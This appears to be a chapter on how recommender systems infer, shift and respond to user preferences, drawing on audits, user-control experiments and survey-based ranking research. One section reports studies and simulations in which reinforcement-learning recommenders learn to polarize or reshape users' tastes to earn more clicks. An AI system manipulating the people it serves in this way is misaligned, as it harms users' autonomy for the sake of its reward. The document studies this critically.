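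In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the suggestions beside the current video after about 30 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. A longer far-right history made the home page slower to adjust. If YouTube treats dashcam crashes the same way, Lena could change the suggestions beside her videos within a few evenings, but the crashes on her home page might linger.

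Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine how partisan their viewing is. Their results make it hard to blame YouTube's default suggestions for the most extreme viewing. But the real histories include videos people may have found through earlier recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have watched, or liked, if YouTube had never recommended anything. The histories came from desktop computers in 2021 and 2022, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The results also don't cover the algorithm YouTube used before its 2019 changes.

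### Changing the suggestions

Chaney and Stewart later worked on experiments that did change what people saw, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube recommendations. In three of the four experiments, participants watched or skipped a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four suggestions, continuing for up to five videos. For some people, three of the four suggestions shared the political slant of the video they had just seen. For others, the suggestions were evenly split. Participants answered questions about their opinions a week before watching and more questions afterward.

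The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning people to a series of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed about the same. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

The slanted suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had little effect on their political attitudes. Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased viewing of balanced news without detectably changing attitudes.

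Sessions in these experiments lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of exposure or on a small group of susceptible people. Opinions also differ from tastes. Someone can watch an hour of videos about gun control without changing her mind about the law, but end up wanting more videos about guns or none at all.

Kasangu and colleagues asked 166 people which of 12 news topics they liked, had them use a news feed, and 48 hours later showed them a second feed with either mostly familiar or mostly unfamiliar kinds of article. Topic preferences didn't change significantly, but participants answered the second set of topic questions before they saw the second feed. The result therefore shows only that the preferences were fairly stable over two days, not whether the second feed changed them.

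### Predictions that move ratings

The clearest experimental evidence that a recommender can change what people say they like comes from a 2003 study by Dan Cosley and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. They asked MovieLens users to re-rate films, and next to some films the site displayed a false prediction, one star above or below the person's earlier rating. People's new ratings moved towards the false predictions. Users also noticed something was wrong, since those who saw the false predictions were less satisfied with the system.

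Those users were recalling films they might have seen years earlier, so a hint could easily have affected their ratings. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reduced this problem in 2013 by having people watch a television programme and rate it immediately afterwards. Participants shown a high predicted rating gave higher ratings than those shown a low one. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. In a further experiment, the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction.

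When people see a predicted rating before giving their own, their rating tends to move towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. It makes a recommender look more accurate than it is, because the prediction influences the rating used to check it. Suppose viewers would give a film three stars, the system predicts four, and each viewer moves a third of the way towards the prediction. They give it 3.33 stars on average, so the error appears to be 0.67 stars instead of 1. If the system then predicts 3.33 for the next group, that group gives it 3.11, and the group after that about 3.04. In this example, anchoring slows the correction but doesn't prevent it. An error could last much longer if the system stopped showing the film after a low prediction.

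These experiments don't establish that people's tastes changed. Someone who feels vaguely positive about a programme has to turn that feeling into a number, and a prediction on the screen suggests one. The prediction may change her rating without making her enjoy the programme more or making her keener to watch the next episode. People may also partly work out what they like from what they have done. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites research suggesting that preferences often follow behaviour. That would be a more direct way for recommendations to create a taste, but neither rating experiment tested it.

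### When a system gains by changing people

A recommender can change its users without any intent to do so, but some researchers worry that certain systems would have an incentive to change them. Their argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize its total reward over a series of actions instead of the reward from the next one.

Suppose Lena clicks on 50% of baking videos and 40% of crash videos. Each crash video she sees makes her 4 percentage points more likely to click on the next, up to a limit of 80%. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click will always show her baking, and over 100 videos it will get about 50 clicks. A system that maximizes total clicks over the 100 videos will show her crashes from the start. It gets slightly fewer clicks on the first three videos, but averages 5.8 clicks from the first ten and 72 from the other 90, for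 a total of about 78.

The same arithmetic would apply if choral concerts were the habit-forming videos, because the system favors tastes that bring reliable clicks, whether or not they are harmful. It can learn by trial and error that showing crash videos early leads to more clicks later, without a plan or any concept of taste.

In 2021, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh demonstrated this in a simulation of a system that recommends political posts. The system learned to polarize its simulated users early on, then earned more clicks by showing them posts that suited their new views. The researchers had designed those users so that posts could polarize them. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can find and exploit such a weakness if it exists. It doesn't show how easily real people's views change, or that any company's recommender has learned to do this. The experiments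 by Liu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that real political opinions shift as readily as the simulated ones, at least within half an hour.

There are also good reasons to train recommenders over long periods. Boutilier and colleagues at Google recommend it because systems that consider only the next response can sacrifice users' long-term gains. Whether users benefit depends largely on the reward. If a system is rewarded for what people really get from the service, it deserves some credit for introducing someone to a lasting new interest. If it is rewarded for clicks, it gets the same credit for introducing a taste that person would rather not have.

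In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies use past behaviour to estimate how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, then penalize the recommender for pushing them outside a range considered safe. This worked in simulations. But the company has to decide which shifts are safe, and according to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Carroll and colleagues treated the changes that random recommendations would cause in a person as natural. Random recommendations aren't obviously a better influence on someone than chosen ones, and they could leave her without an interest she would have been delighted to discover.

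Another proposal is to choose items according to the preferences a person would have had if she had never used the system. That removes the incentive to change her tastes, since the system gains nothing from the new ones. But if YouTube introduced Lena to Renaissance music and she came to love it, the system would have to keep recommending as if she didn't.

### Accurate before or after?

If Lena's tastes do change, "accurate" becomes ambiguous. Suppose a model estimated in October that she would click on 40% of crash videos, and by April she clicks on 80%. Each figure can be right for its own date, so the prediction test still works, and an interest profile can be dated in the same way. The endorsement test is harder to apply, because in October Lena would have objected to spending her evenings on crashes, and by April she might say that she likes them and that nobody should interfere. Following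 her October wishes overrides the person now using the system, but following her April wishes can justify any change the system has caused, provided she has come to approve of it.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* proposes asking people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise but wish she liked it. People also care how their tastes change. Lena might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by reading about it and going to a few performances, but unhappy to acquire it because an app had worn down her resistance.

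If a recommender could predict that a set of videos would change someone's tastes, it could ask her permission before showing them, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they are going to see. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred. If it infers that she has come to like 1970s musicals, she could say whether that fits the tastes she wants to have, and if it doesn't, the system could treat her viewing of them as an exception.

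Asking a viewer's permission to change her tastes would require a good forecast of how videos will change her, and none of the experiments on YouTube or news feeds provides one. It would also be absurd to warn her before every video that it might slightly change what she likes.

Her answers might also be unreliable. Asking her which tastes she would like to have seems even more likely than an ordinary survey to produce answers like her tick beside "science documentaries". She also may not want to lose every pleasure she feels guilty about.

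Some wishes should probably also count for more than others. *Recognising the importance of preference change* says that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Lena loves a series and only faintly wishes she had better taste, a system that hides it doesn't help her. The same paper points out that defining someone's real interests as what she would want after calm, informed reflection already involves choosing which of her states of mind to trust. Some people feel most themselves when they are excited or moved, and they could reasonably object if a system always deferred to their calmer moods.

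Meta-preferences can change too, although they are supposed to be more stable than other preferences. For example, walking past a burger restaurant may make someone want a burger without making her stop wanting to be healthy. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* acknowledges that a recommender might learn to change a person's meta-preferences as well, and could then change her other tastes with her approval.

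Asking at both dates would settle some cases. If Lena would have agreed in October to become a fan of choral music and is glad of it in April, it is hard to object. If she would have refused the crash videos in October and still wishes in April that she didn't watch them, YouTube should show her fewer. It is much harder to know what to do for someone who would have refused to become an opera fan and is now delighted to be one.

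## What happens when users try to correct the model

If Lena wants fewer crash videos and more choral music, she can try telling the system. YouTube has buttons for rejecting a video or a channel, and Instagram and Facebook now let people edit a list of topics or write a request in their own words. This feedback comes directly from her, but it changes what she sees only if several parts of the recommender use it.

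### The path of a correction

Suppose she adds "choral music" to a topic list and removes "dashcam crashes". The system has to store both edits, work out which videos each phrase covers, get some choral videos onto the shortlist and rank them high enough for her to see. It also has to keep applying the edits when she later watches something that contradicts them.

| Step | What can go wrong | Controls most at risk |
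|---|---|---|
| Storing the statement | The system records nothing, or misreads the request | Written requests |
| Matching it to videos | The system treats too few or too many videos as similar | "Dislike", "Not interested", removed topics |
| Finding candidates | No suitable videos reach the shortlist | Added topics |
| Ranking | Predicted engagement outweighs the request | Added topics |
| Keeping the correction | Later viewing outweighs it | Single button presses, deleted history |

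Feedback buttons are hard to interpret because they don't record the user's reason for pressing them. If Lena presses "Not interested" on a crash compilation, she may be tired of crashes, dislike that channel or have seen the video already. "Don't recommend channel" is clearer, but she may still see crash videos from other channels. Deleting a video from her history removes only one piece of evidence about her tastes.

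The Meta system that Guo and colleagues describe stores people's own edits separately from the interests it infers, so later inferences can't overwrite them. Inferred interests need support from a person's history, but Lena could add choral music without ever having watched any. The system then looks for choral videos in several ways, including a word search and a search for items with similar vectors. It temporarily raises their ranking and can reserve a few top positions for them.

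Removing "dashcam crashes" doesn't erase months of crash viewing from Lena's user representation, so the ordinary recommender may keep finding similar videos unless something blocks them.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's controls worked. Its report, *Does this button work?*, covers 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. They shared about 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, according to Mozilla's report as quoted in infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022).

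For Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to five groups and gave them all a new button for rejecting YouTube videos. In four groups, clicking the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a removal from watch history. In the control group, it sent nothing, so that group's later recommendations show how often videos similar to the rejected ones came back without any feedback from the button.

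Mozilla's researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. They called a recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. Assistants checked about 40,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the rest.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
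| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that Mozilla had picked as likely to be similar and the assistants then checked. Mozilla used its model to estimate that about 2.3% of all recommendations to the control group were bad. If the same percentages applied to all recommendations, "Don't recommend channel" would reduce bad recommendations from 23 per thousand to about 13, and "Not interested" would reduce them to about 20.

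Mozilla concluded that the controls were inadequate. That seems fair for the weaker buttons, but in measuring them Mozilla assumed that someone who rejects a video also rejects everything similar. In one of its examples, a volunteer rejected a Fox News clip titled "Tucker: Justin Trudeau is attacking human rights" and later got another clip of the same presenter on a different subject. The volunteer may have been tired of the presenter, or only of Canadian politics.

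The channel button is a clearer test because its instruction leaves little room for interpretation. After people used it, the rejected channel still made up about 0.1% of their recommendations, compared with 0.4% in the control group. Some people may have returned to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

The controls worked slightly better on the home page than in the suggestions beside a playing video, which fits YouTube's explanation that those suggestions depend mainly on the current video. Similar videos also became rarer over time even without feedback. If Lena presses a button and sees fewer crash videos a month later, the button may be only part of the reason.

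### Bots that reject every video

"Not interested" did far better in an audit with simulated users. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had each bot watch 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or the American political right, and then repeatedly use one method to get rid of it. On average, pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. No method significantly reduced the topic's recommendations beside videos that were playing.

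The two studies collected data within a few months of each other, so the gap between 88% and 11% probably comes mostly from how each study used the button and measured its effect. The bots repeatedly rejected videos on the topic, refreshing the page each time and watching nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and watch a similar one an hour later. Mozilla also included the suggestions beside videos, where the buttons have little effect. "Not interested" can apparently clear a topic from the home page if someone uses it every time the topic appears, but occasional use achieves much less.

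Few people are likely to be so persistent. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu, Wu and Resnick found that 44% didn't know the button existed. Convenience also seems to matter. In Mozilla's experiment, people with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per thousand videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who had only YouTube's own menus. The difference wasn't statistically significant overall because people varied widely, but it was significant among those who gave feedback 50 times or fewer.

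TikTok's "Not interested" button also works under controlled conditions. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. In an early test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that started skipping it, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The last figure wasn't significantly different from that for accounts with no history.

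In the main experiment, accounts using the button watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, so TikTok received both a positive and a negative signal. In 10 of the 15 runs, the button still reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did.

After 200 videos of rejecting the topic with the button or skipping it, some accounts began watching it again. Among accounts that had only skipped the topic, those that resumed watching got significantly more of it than those that kept skipping. This happened in 11 of the 15 runs, compared with five runs for accounts that had used the button.

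Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but it isn't always a fault. A person who returns to cooking videos may have changed her mind, but someone trying to give up sports betting might want her earlier rejections to count for more than one weak evening. TikTok can't distinguish these two people from their viewing alone. The simulated accounts also had only one interest each and never replaced it with a new one, whereas real people often do.

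*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) points to a possible failure at the storage step. The data exports it examined, provided under European privacy law, suggested that TikTok's recommender may not take explicit actions into account in some audits. Its results also differed considerably from those of the studies it repeated, which were three years older, so the buttons may work differently now than in any of these tests.

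### Topic lists and written requests

People can use buttons like these only after an unwanted video appears, whereas a topic list lets them ask for something in advance. Instagram began testing such a list, called "Your Algorithm", for Reels in October 2025 and launched it in December. It extended the list to its Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to Social Media Today. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that users used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that this "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over.

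Facebook introduced its own version in October 2026. People can add and manage topics for their feed and Reels or describe what they want in their own words, and Meta says recommendations respond within the same session. After people press "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. That could help with matching, since Lena could explain that she is tired of crashes but doesn't mind cars.

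The lists mainly control subjects, not where posts come from or how many are ads. In Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, a reporter who had tried Instagram's version says it wouldn't accept either "posts from people I follow" or a request for fewer ads. Lena's actual wish, to watch a baking video or two and have the television off by ten, isn't a subject either.

Social Media Today predicts that people won't use these lists, because they prefer a feed that adjusts itself, but it gives no figures. Neither Meta's announcement nor Guo and colleagues' paper reports what share of users edit their lists. The prediction is plausible, given how many people hadn't heard of YouTube's button. But Mozilla's experiment suggests that use depends partly on how easy a control is to reach, and Facebook has put the new tools in the menu on every post.

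### What an edit changes on Instagram

Guo and colleagues report that among Instagram users who added interests and then viewed more than ten videos, the average user got a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. This standard is easy to meet, since one matching video per interest is enough and some would have appeared anyway.

To find out how much the system itself contributed, Meta ran a randomized experiment, switching off more of the system's delivery parts for each successive group of users.

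| Part switched off, in order | Further loss in same-day matches |
|---|---|
| Temporary ranking boosts | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 percentage points |
| Dedicated search for candidates | 13.7 percentage points |
| Total | 33.5 percentage points |

If the full system's rate in this experiment was close to 79.6%, the ordinary recommender alone would have supplied a match for about 46% of new interests. That figure is approximate because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of success. The share of the loss attributed to each part also depends on the order in which Meta removed them. Meta removed the dedicated search last, after the boosts for the videos it found were already gone. If Meta had removed the search first, the boosts would have had fewer videos to work on, and the search would probably have accounted for more of the loss.

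An added topic can also flood a feed. If every choral video got a boost, Lena might see little else, so the system tracks how much of each topic a person has recently seen and promotes a topic less when they have seen a lot of it. In a six-day experiment, updating this count in real time and adjusting the limits reduced Meta's measure of flooding by 15.4%.

Conversely, a request can stay on the list after the system has stopped acting on it. Meta's system used to stop its dedicated search for a topic once the request reached a certain age. Under a new policy, it returns to older requests that have had little recent exposure. This change raised by 8.3% the share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds.

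Removing a topic is harder than adding one because a single crash video makes a removal fail, whereas one choral video is enough for an addition to succeed by Meta's standard. Suppose 20 crash videos would otherwise reach Lena's feed, and the system has a 95% chance of recognising each one. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Instagram already had a filter that removed suppressed topics by clusters of related items. In another randomized experiment, Meta also lowered the ranking of ordinary recommendations that resembled the suppressed topic. This reduced the share of suppressed topics that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% at seven days, 15.3% at 14 days and 24.0% at 28 days.

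These are relative changes, so if half of suppressed topics reappeared the same day under the old filter, about 44% would still reappear with the extra demotion. The experiment is good evidence that the extra demotion helps, but Guo and colleagues don't report how often people see a topic again after removing it.

### Liked more but watched less

People show mixed signs of enjoying the topics they request. Guo and colleagues studied people who had declared at least one interest. These people liked 11.55% of the videos that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of their other recommendations. They also tapped positive controls 6.44 times for every negative tap on matching videos, compared with 2.95 times on the others. But they watched matching videos for about 10% less time per showing, and they skipped 1.6 percentage points more of them within three seconds.

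One explanation is that impulse and deliberation conflict. Lena might click "like" on a choral video because she is glad to see it, then move on, but keep watching crash videos she doesn't much value. A recommender that ranked by watch time would then place her declared interests lower on the page than one that ranked by likes.

But this comparison wasn't randomized, and the difference could have a more mundane explanation. Videos on declared interests may be shorter, for example, and someone who watches a 27-second clip to the end spends 10% less time on it than on a 30-second one.

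Poor matches could also account for some of the difference in viewing time, since a separate model judged only 87.2% of the matched showings to be on topic. If people watched the on-topic ones for as long as their other recommendations and skipped the rest immediately, average viewing time would fall by about 13%, more than the actual gap. Real viewers wouldn't follow this pattern exactly, and ordinary recommendations include mistakes too.

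The system also promotes requested videos that it would ordinarily rank lower. It chose most of the other recommendations for their predicted engagement, so the promoted videos probably hold people's attention less well.

The higher like rate could arise without anyone preferring the matching videos. Suppose one user likes 15% of everything she sees, and 40 of her 100 videos match a declared interest. Another likes 5% of everything, and only 10 of her 100 videos match. Together they like 13% of the matching videos and 9% of the others, although each likes both kinds equally often.

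Meta also compared the matching videos with videos people watched through Instagram's search. The matching videos had nearly twice the like rate, and people watched them for 26% longer per showing. The comparison is inconclusive, because people who search may be looking for one particular thing and leave when they find it.

The likes may also be instructions. Someone who has just asked for choral music may like the first few choral videos so that Instagram sends more, even if she doesn't think much of the singing.

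### Reacting to steer the feed

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adjust their reactions in this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed 657 of them, excluding the rest for technical failures, failed attention checks or extreme results. They told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes.

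Participants listened to music in two five-minute sessions. Before the second, some were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some were told that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no such information. The player actually chose songs at random, so the groups heard the same kind of music on average.

People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard that listening time mattered. Those expecting personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who weren't, and skipped three more songs within five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time on average, apparently to give the system more information.

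Some participants may have pressed the buttons just because the instructions mentioned them. But that can't easily explain why people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing, since neither group's instructions mentioned the buttons. Participants also behaved differently when they were promised recommendations, although the promise didn't suggest any particular action. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's reactions depend on how they think the algorithm will use those reactions, at least during a short session on an unfamiliar music player.

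People who give more likes may only be making an existing preference easier to see, but some participants admitted to misleading reactions. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feeds, used private browsing, or kept separate accounts for links from friends. One played things on YouTube and left the room.

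About 47% of participants in Cen and colleagues' experiment described steering algorithms outside it. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten sessions, and Cen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have prompted people to remember doing it.

For someone who reacts strategically, the value of a click has two parts:

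value of clicking = enjoyment now + expected effect on later recommendations

Suppose Lena would enjoy a crash video 1 unit more than whatever else she might watch. She expects a click to bring five more crash videos that week, each of which she would enjoy 0.5 units less than the video it replaces. Clicking would leave her 1.5 units worse off overall (1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5), so she scrolls past. A system that assumes people click on whatever appeals to them will wrongly infer that the video didn't appeal to her.

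Users' attempts to correct the model also make it harder to compare algorithms. A company may take an increase in likes under a new ranking system as evidence that people prefer it, but Cen and colleagues point out that users might like its recommendations less and be pressing the button more often to change them. A company could even raise the number of likes by announcing that likes matter, without changing anyone's taste or any recommendation.

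When people react to videos with the recommender in mind, their behaviour can still move closer to what they would endorse. If Lena skips the crash video because watching it would affect tomorrow's recommendations, she is thinking further ahead than when she clicks without considering that. But this works only if she is right about how the system will respond. She might click "dislike" on every crash compilation she opens, hoping to get rid of them, but in Mozilla's test the button prevented only 12% of bad recommendations.

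## How systems can learn from surveys and reflection

Buttons and topic lists help only people who take the trouble to use them. A company can ask people what they thought of a video, but few people would put up with a question after every one. So companies ask about a tiny share of what people see and train a model to predict their answers about the rest.

The company shows a short survey after a random sample of recommendations. It then trains a model to predict the answers from data it already records, such as how much of a video the person watched, whether she pressed "like" and what the video was about. The model can then estimate how anyone would answer about any video, even if they have never seen a survey, and the ranking system adds that estimate to the video's score. According to *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), large platforms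 usually rank by a weighted sum of predicted engagement, predicted survey answers and scores from classifiers that apply their content policies.

Suppose a video service uses this formula:

score = expected minutes watched + w × P(says it was worth her time)

Suppose a recommender scores each video by taking the number of minutes it expects a person to watch and adding *w* times the probability that the person would say the video was worth their time. It expects Lena to watch a crash compilation for 6 minutes and a baking video for 4. It estimates a 20% chance that she would say the crash compilation was worth her time, and a 70% chance for the baking video. If *w* is 0, the crash compilation ranks first. If *w* is 6, the crash compilation scores 6 + 6 × 0.2 = 7.2 and the baking video scores 4 + 6 × 0.7 = 8.2. The baking video ranks first whenever *w* is above 4.

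### Where errors enter

Those percentages are guesses about answers Lena never gave. If recorded behaviour is a poor predictor of how people answer, the model's estimates will stay close to the average for all videos. If it predicts 35% for the crashes and 55% for the baking, with *w* still at 6, the crashes score 8.1 and the baking 7.3, so the survey no longer changes the order. The company could raise *w* above 10, but that would also give more influence to the model's mistakes.

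The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the company surveys 1,000 people who think a crash compilation was worth their time and 1,000 who think it wasn't. If 10% of the first group answer and 5% of the second, 100 of the 150 answers are favourable, or 67% instead of 50%. The company can give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond, much as it can correct ratings for exposure, but only using characteristics it records. Someone in the middle of a long run of crash videos will probably swipe the question away, so the training data won't include the regret she feels an hour later.

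The wording of a survey question matters too. After watching a crash compilation, Lena might say that it was barely worth her time, that it matched her interests moderately well, and that she will probably watch more. All three answers can be honest, but training a system on each would produce a different page.

### Asking people whether they will return

Meta compared three such questions in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed users of a personalized video feed in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The new question, which gives the paper its name, asked how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" and drew 63,708 responses. Other users answered either "Was this video worth your time?" or a question about how well the video matched their interests. The surveys appeared at random, even after videos that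 people had skipped, so they also covered videos that made no impression.

The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day, defined as watching more than a minimal number of recommended videos. Their baseline model used each person's past 28 days of engagement, activity that day, reactions to the video, age group and time on the platform. They added one survey answer at a time to this model.

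| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With match to interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks someone who returned above someone who didn't. Only the question about returning improved the predictions significantly, and its answers affected them more than likes, shares or comments did.

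Five percentage points is a lot for one answer about one video. The answer may reflect the person as much as the video. The baseline accounted for how active people had been, but not for whether someone was tired of the app and about to quit. Such a person might tick "unlikely" after almost any video. Her answer would predict her absence well but would help much less in choosing between two videos for her.

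For the live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict favourable answers and used it to adjust the existing ranking score. A video with a predicted probability *p* above 0.76 got a fixed boost. A video with *p* below 0.38 lost β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Videos in between kept their score. If β were 0.5, a video with a *p* of 0.2 would lose 0.09. They chose the upper cutoff so that people would answer favourably about roughly 80% of the boosted videos. For the penalty, they accepted a cutoff at which people would answer unfavourably about roughly 60% of the demoted videos.

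Over the 14-day experiment, "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, reports of content fell by 1.36%, the like rate rose by 0.169%, and sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. (The paper labels these figures both as percentage changes and as percentage points, but percentage changes make more sense because sessions per user is a count.) The gain in sessions is about three in every 10,000 and could be close to zero.

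The drop in complaints is better evidence that the feed improved, but it doesn't show how much the survey contributed. The model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so a system that only demoted videos people were likely to reject might have achieved some of the same reduction. The paper lists only the statistically significant changes, and watch time isn't among them.

An accurate prediction that someone will return to an app doesn't show that she approves of using it. A smoker may correctly forecast that she will probably buy cigarettes tomorrow and still wish she wouldn't. The survey question "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to measuring approval, but the answers didn't improve predictions of return. This doesn't prove that people return regardless of value, since a single video rarely decides whether someone opens an app. But it does mean that a company can't assume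 that getting people to return also gives them what they approve of, or the reverse. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their next-day model and two-week test can't establish effects on users' longer-run value.

### Quick returns and lasting ones

A company may learn more from when people return than from whether they do. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) models each session as making later visits more likely in two ways. The pull of "moreish" content has a strong effect that fades quickly, while the session's real usefulness has an effect that is weaker at first but lasts longer. Like the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, this model separates impulse from deliberation, but it uses the time between sessions instead of their length.

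The expected rate of visits at any moment is

base rate + Σ (a × f × e^(−f × d) + b × s × e^(−s × d))

The sum runs over past sessions, and *d* is the number of days since each one. *a* and *b* are the average numbers of extra visits that a session directly prompts through impulse and through usefulness. The fade rates are *f* and *s*, with *f* larger than *s*. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it for earthquakes, which make further earthquakes more likely.

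Suppose an evening of crash videos has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, an evening of baking has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, and the fade rates are 2 and 0.1 per day. The extra visits per day are then as follows:

| Time since the session | After crashes | After baking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| One day | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Three days | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| One week | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Each evening directly prompts half a visit in total, so counting visits over a long period wouldn't distinguish them. Counting only the first 24 hours would favour the crashes, which prompt 0.36 extra visits in that time, compared with 0.12 for the other evening. A system that learned to maximize next-day return could therefore pick the less useful videos.

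The model gives each person two vectors, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. Comparing them with the average vector of the items in a session yields *a* and *b*. Training finds the values that best explain when she visits, and the system then ranks items by the usefulness vector alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one solution for the two effects fits the data. In tests on synthetic data, the method recovered both vectors and served the simulated users better than maximizing engagement did.

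The proof shows that the data can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but it is an assumption that the slow one represents what is good for the person. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, in which people may keep coming back whatever their last session was like. Their method would probably treat a habit that took Lena months to form as a sign of usefulness. It could also miss very useful videos that give people no reason to return, such as a clip that shows her how to stop a tap dripping.

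The model also learns each person's vectors only from her own visits, whereas collaborative filtering uses data from similar people. Someone who opens the app twice a week makes about a hundred visits a year, which isn't much data for estimating two long vectors, and her tastes may change during that year.

### Calibrating clicks with a rare signal

A system can learn from a deliberate action that a few people already take, without waiting for people to return. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with notifications that Twitter's models sent to users, such as news that several people they followed had liked a tweet. They treated "value" as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification. Users could press "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They called this button the anchor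 because it determines how users' other actions are interpreted.

An invented example shows how a rarely used button can calibrate what a model infers from common behaviour. Suppose people press the button on 1% of all notifications, and the model starts by assuming that they value half of them. All the presses must come from the half they don't value, so the rate there is 2%. Suppose also that people press it on only 0.2% of the notifications whose tweets they retweeted. If the unvalued notifications in that group also have a rate of 2%, they make up 0.2/2 = 10% of the group. A retweet then implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification.

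This simple method fails when a behaviour itself affects whether people press the button. If the rate among clicked notifications were 3%, the same calculation would make 150% of them unvalued. The real data gave similarly impossible results, with negative probabilities of value for almost every behaviour. A better version still put the chance of value after a click at 32%, below the 50% it started from. Milli, Belli and Hardt worked out that people often click on a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. Once the model allowed for this, the figure for a click rose to 65%, compared with 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link and 93% for replying.

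The model could also learn from combinations of signals. Spending a long time on Twitter after opening a notification from the phone's home screen implied a 91% chance of value, compared with 64% when the person was already in the app. A fixed weight for time spent would treat the two cases alike.

The corrected figures depend on both the anchor and an estimate of how often people click on things they value. To make that estimate, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people clicked on 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones, the click rate for valued notifications would have to be 8%, since the average of 2% and 8% is 5%. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this a rough estimate and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may attract more of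 them without providing more value. The 65% figure for clicks depends largely on this estimate, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement.

They also judged the model mainly by whether its inferences looked reasonable, and they had already changed the model when its inferences did not. They recommend further checks, such as whether the inferred value predicts survey answers and whether people complain or leave when a company optimizes for it.

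The high figure for replies shows what this anchor can miss, since some replies are angry. Someone who spends her lunch break arguing with strangers may never ask to see less of them, so the method would count her arguments as valued. Lena likewise never pressed a button to reject the crash videos she watched. Rejections can identify what people actively don't want, but the lack of a rejection doesn't mean that someone endorses what they see.

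### Asking during browsing

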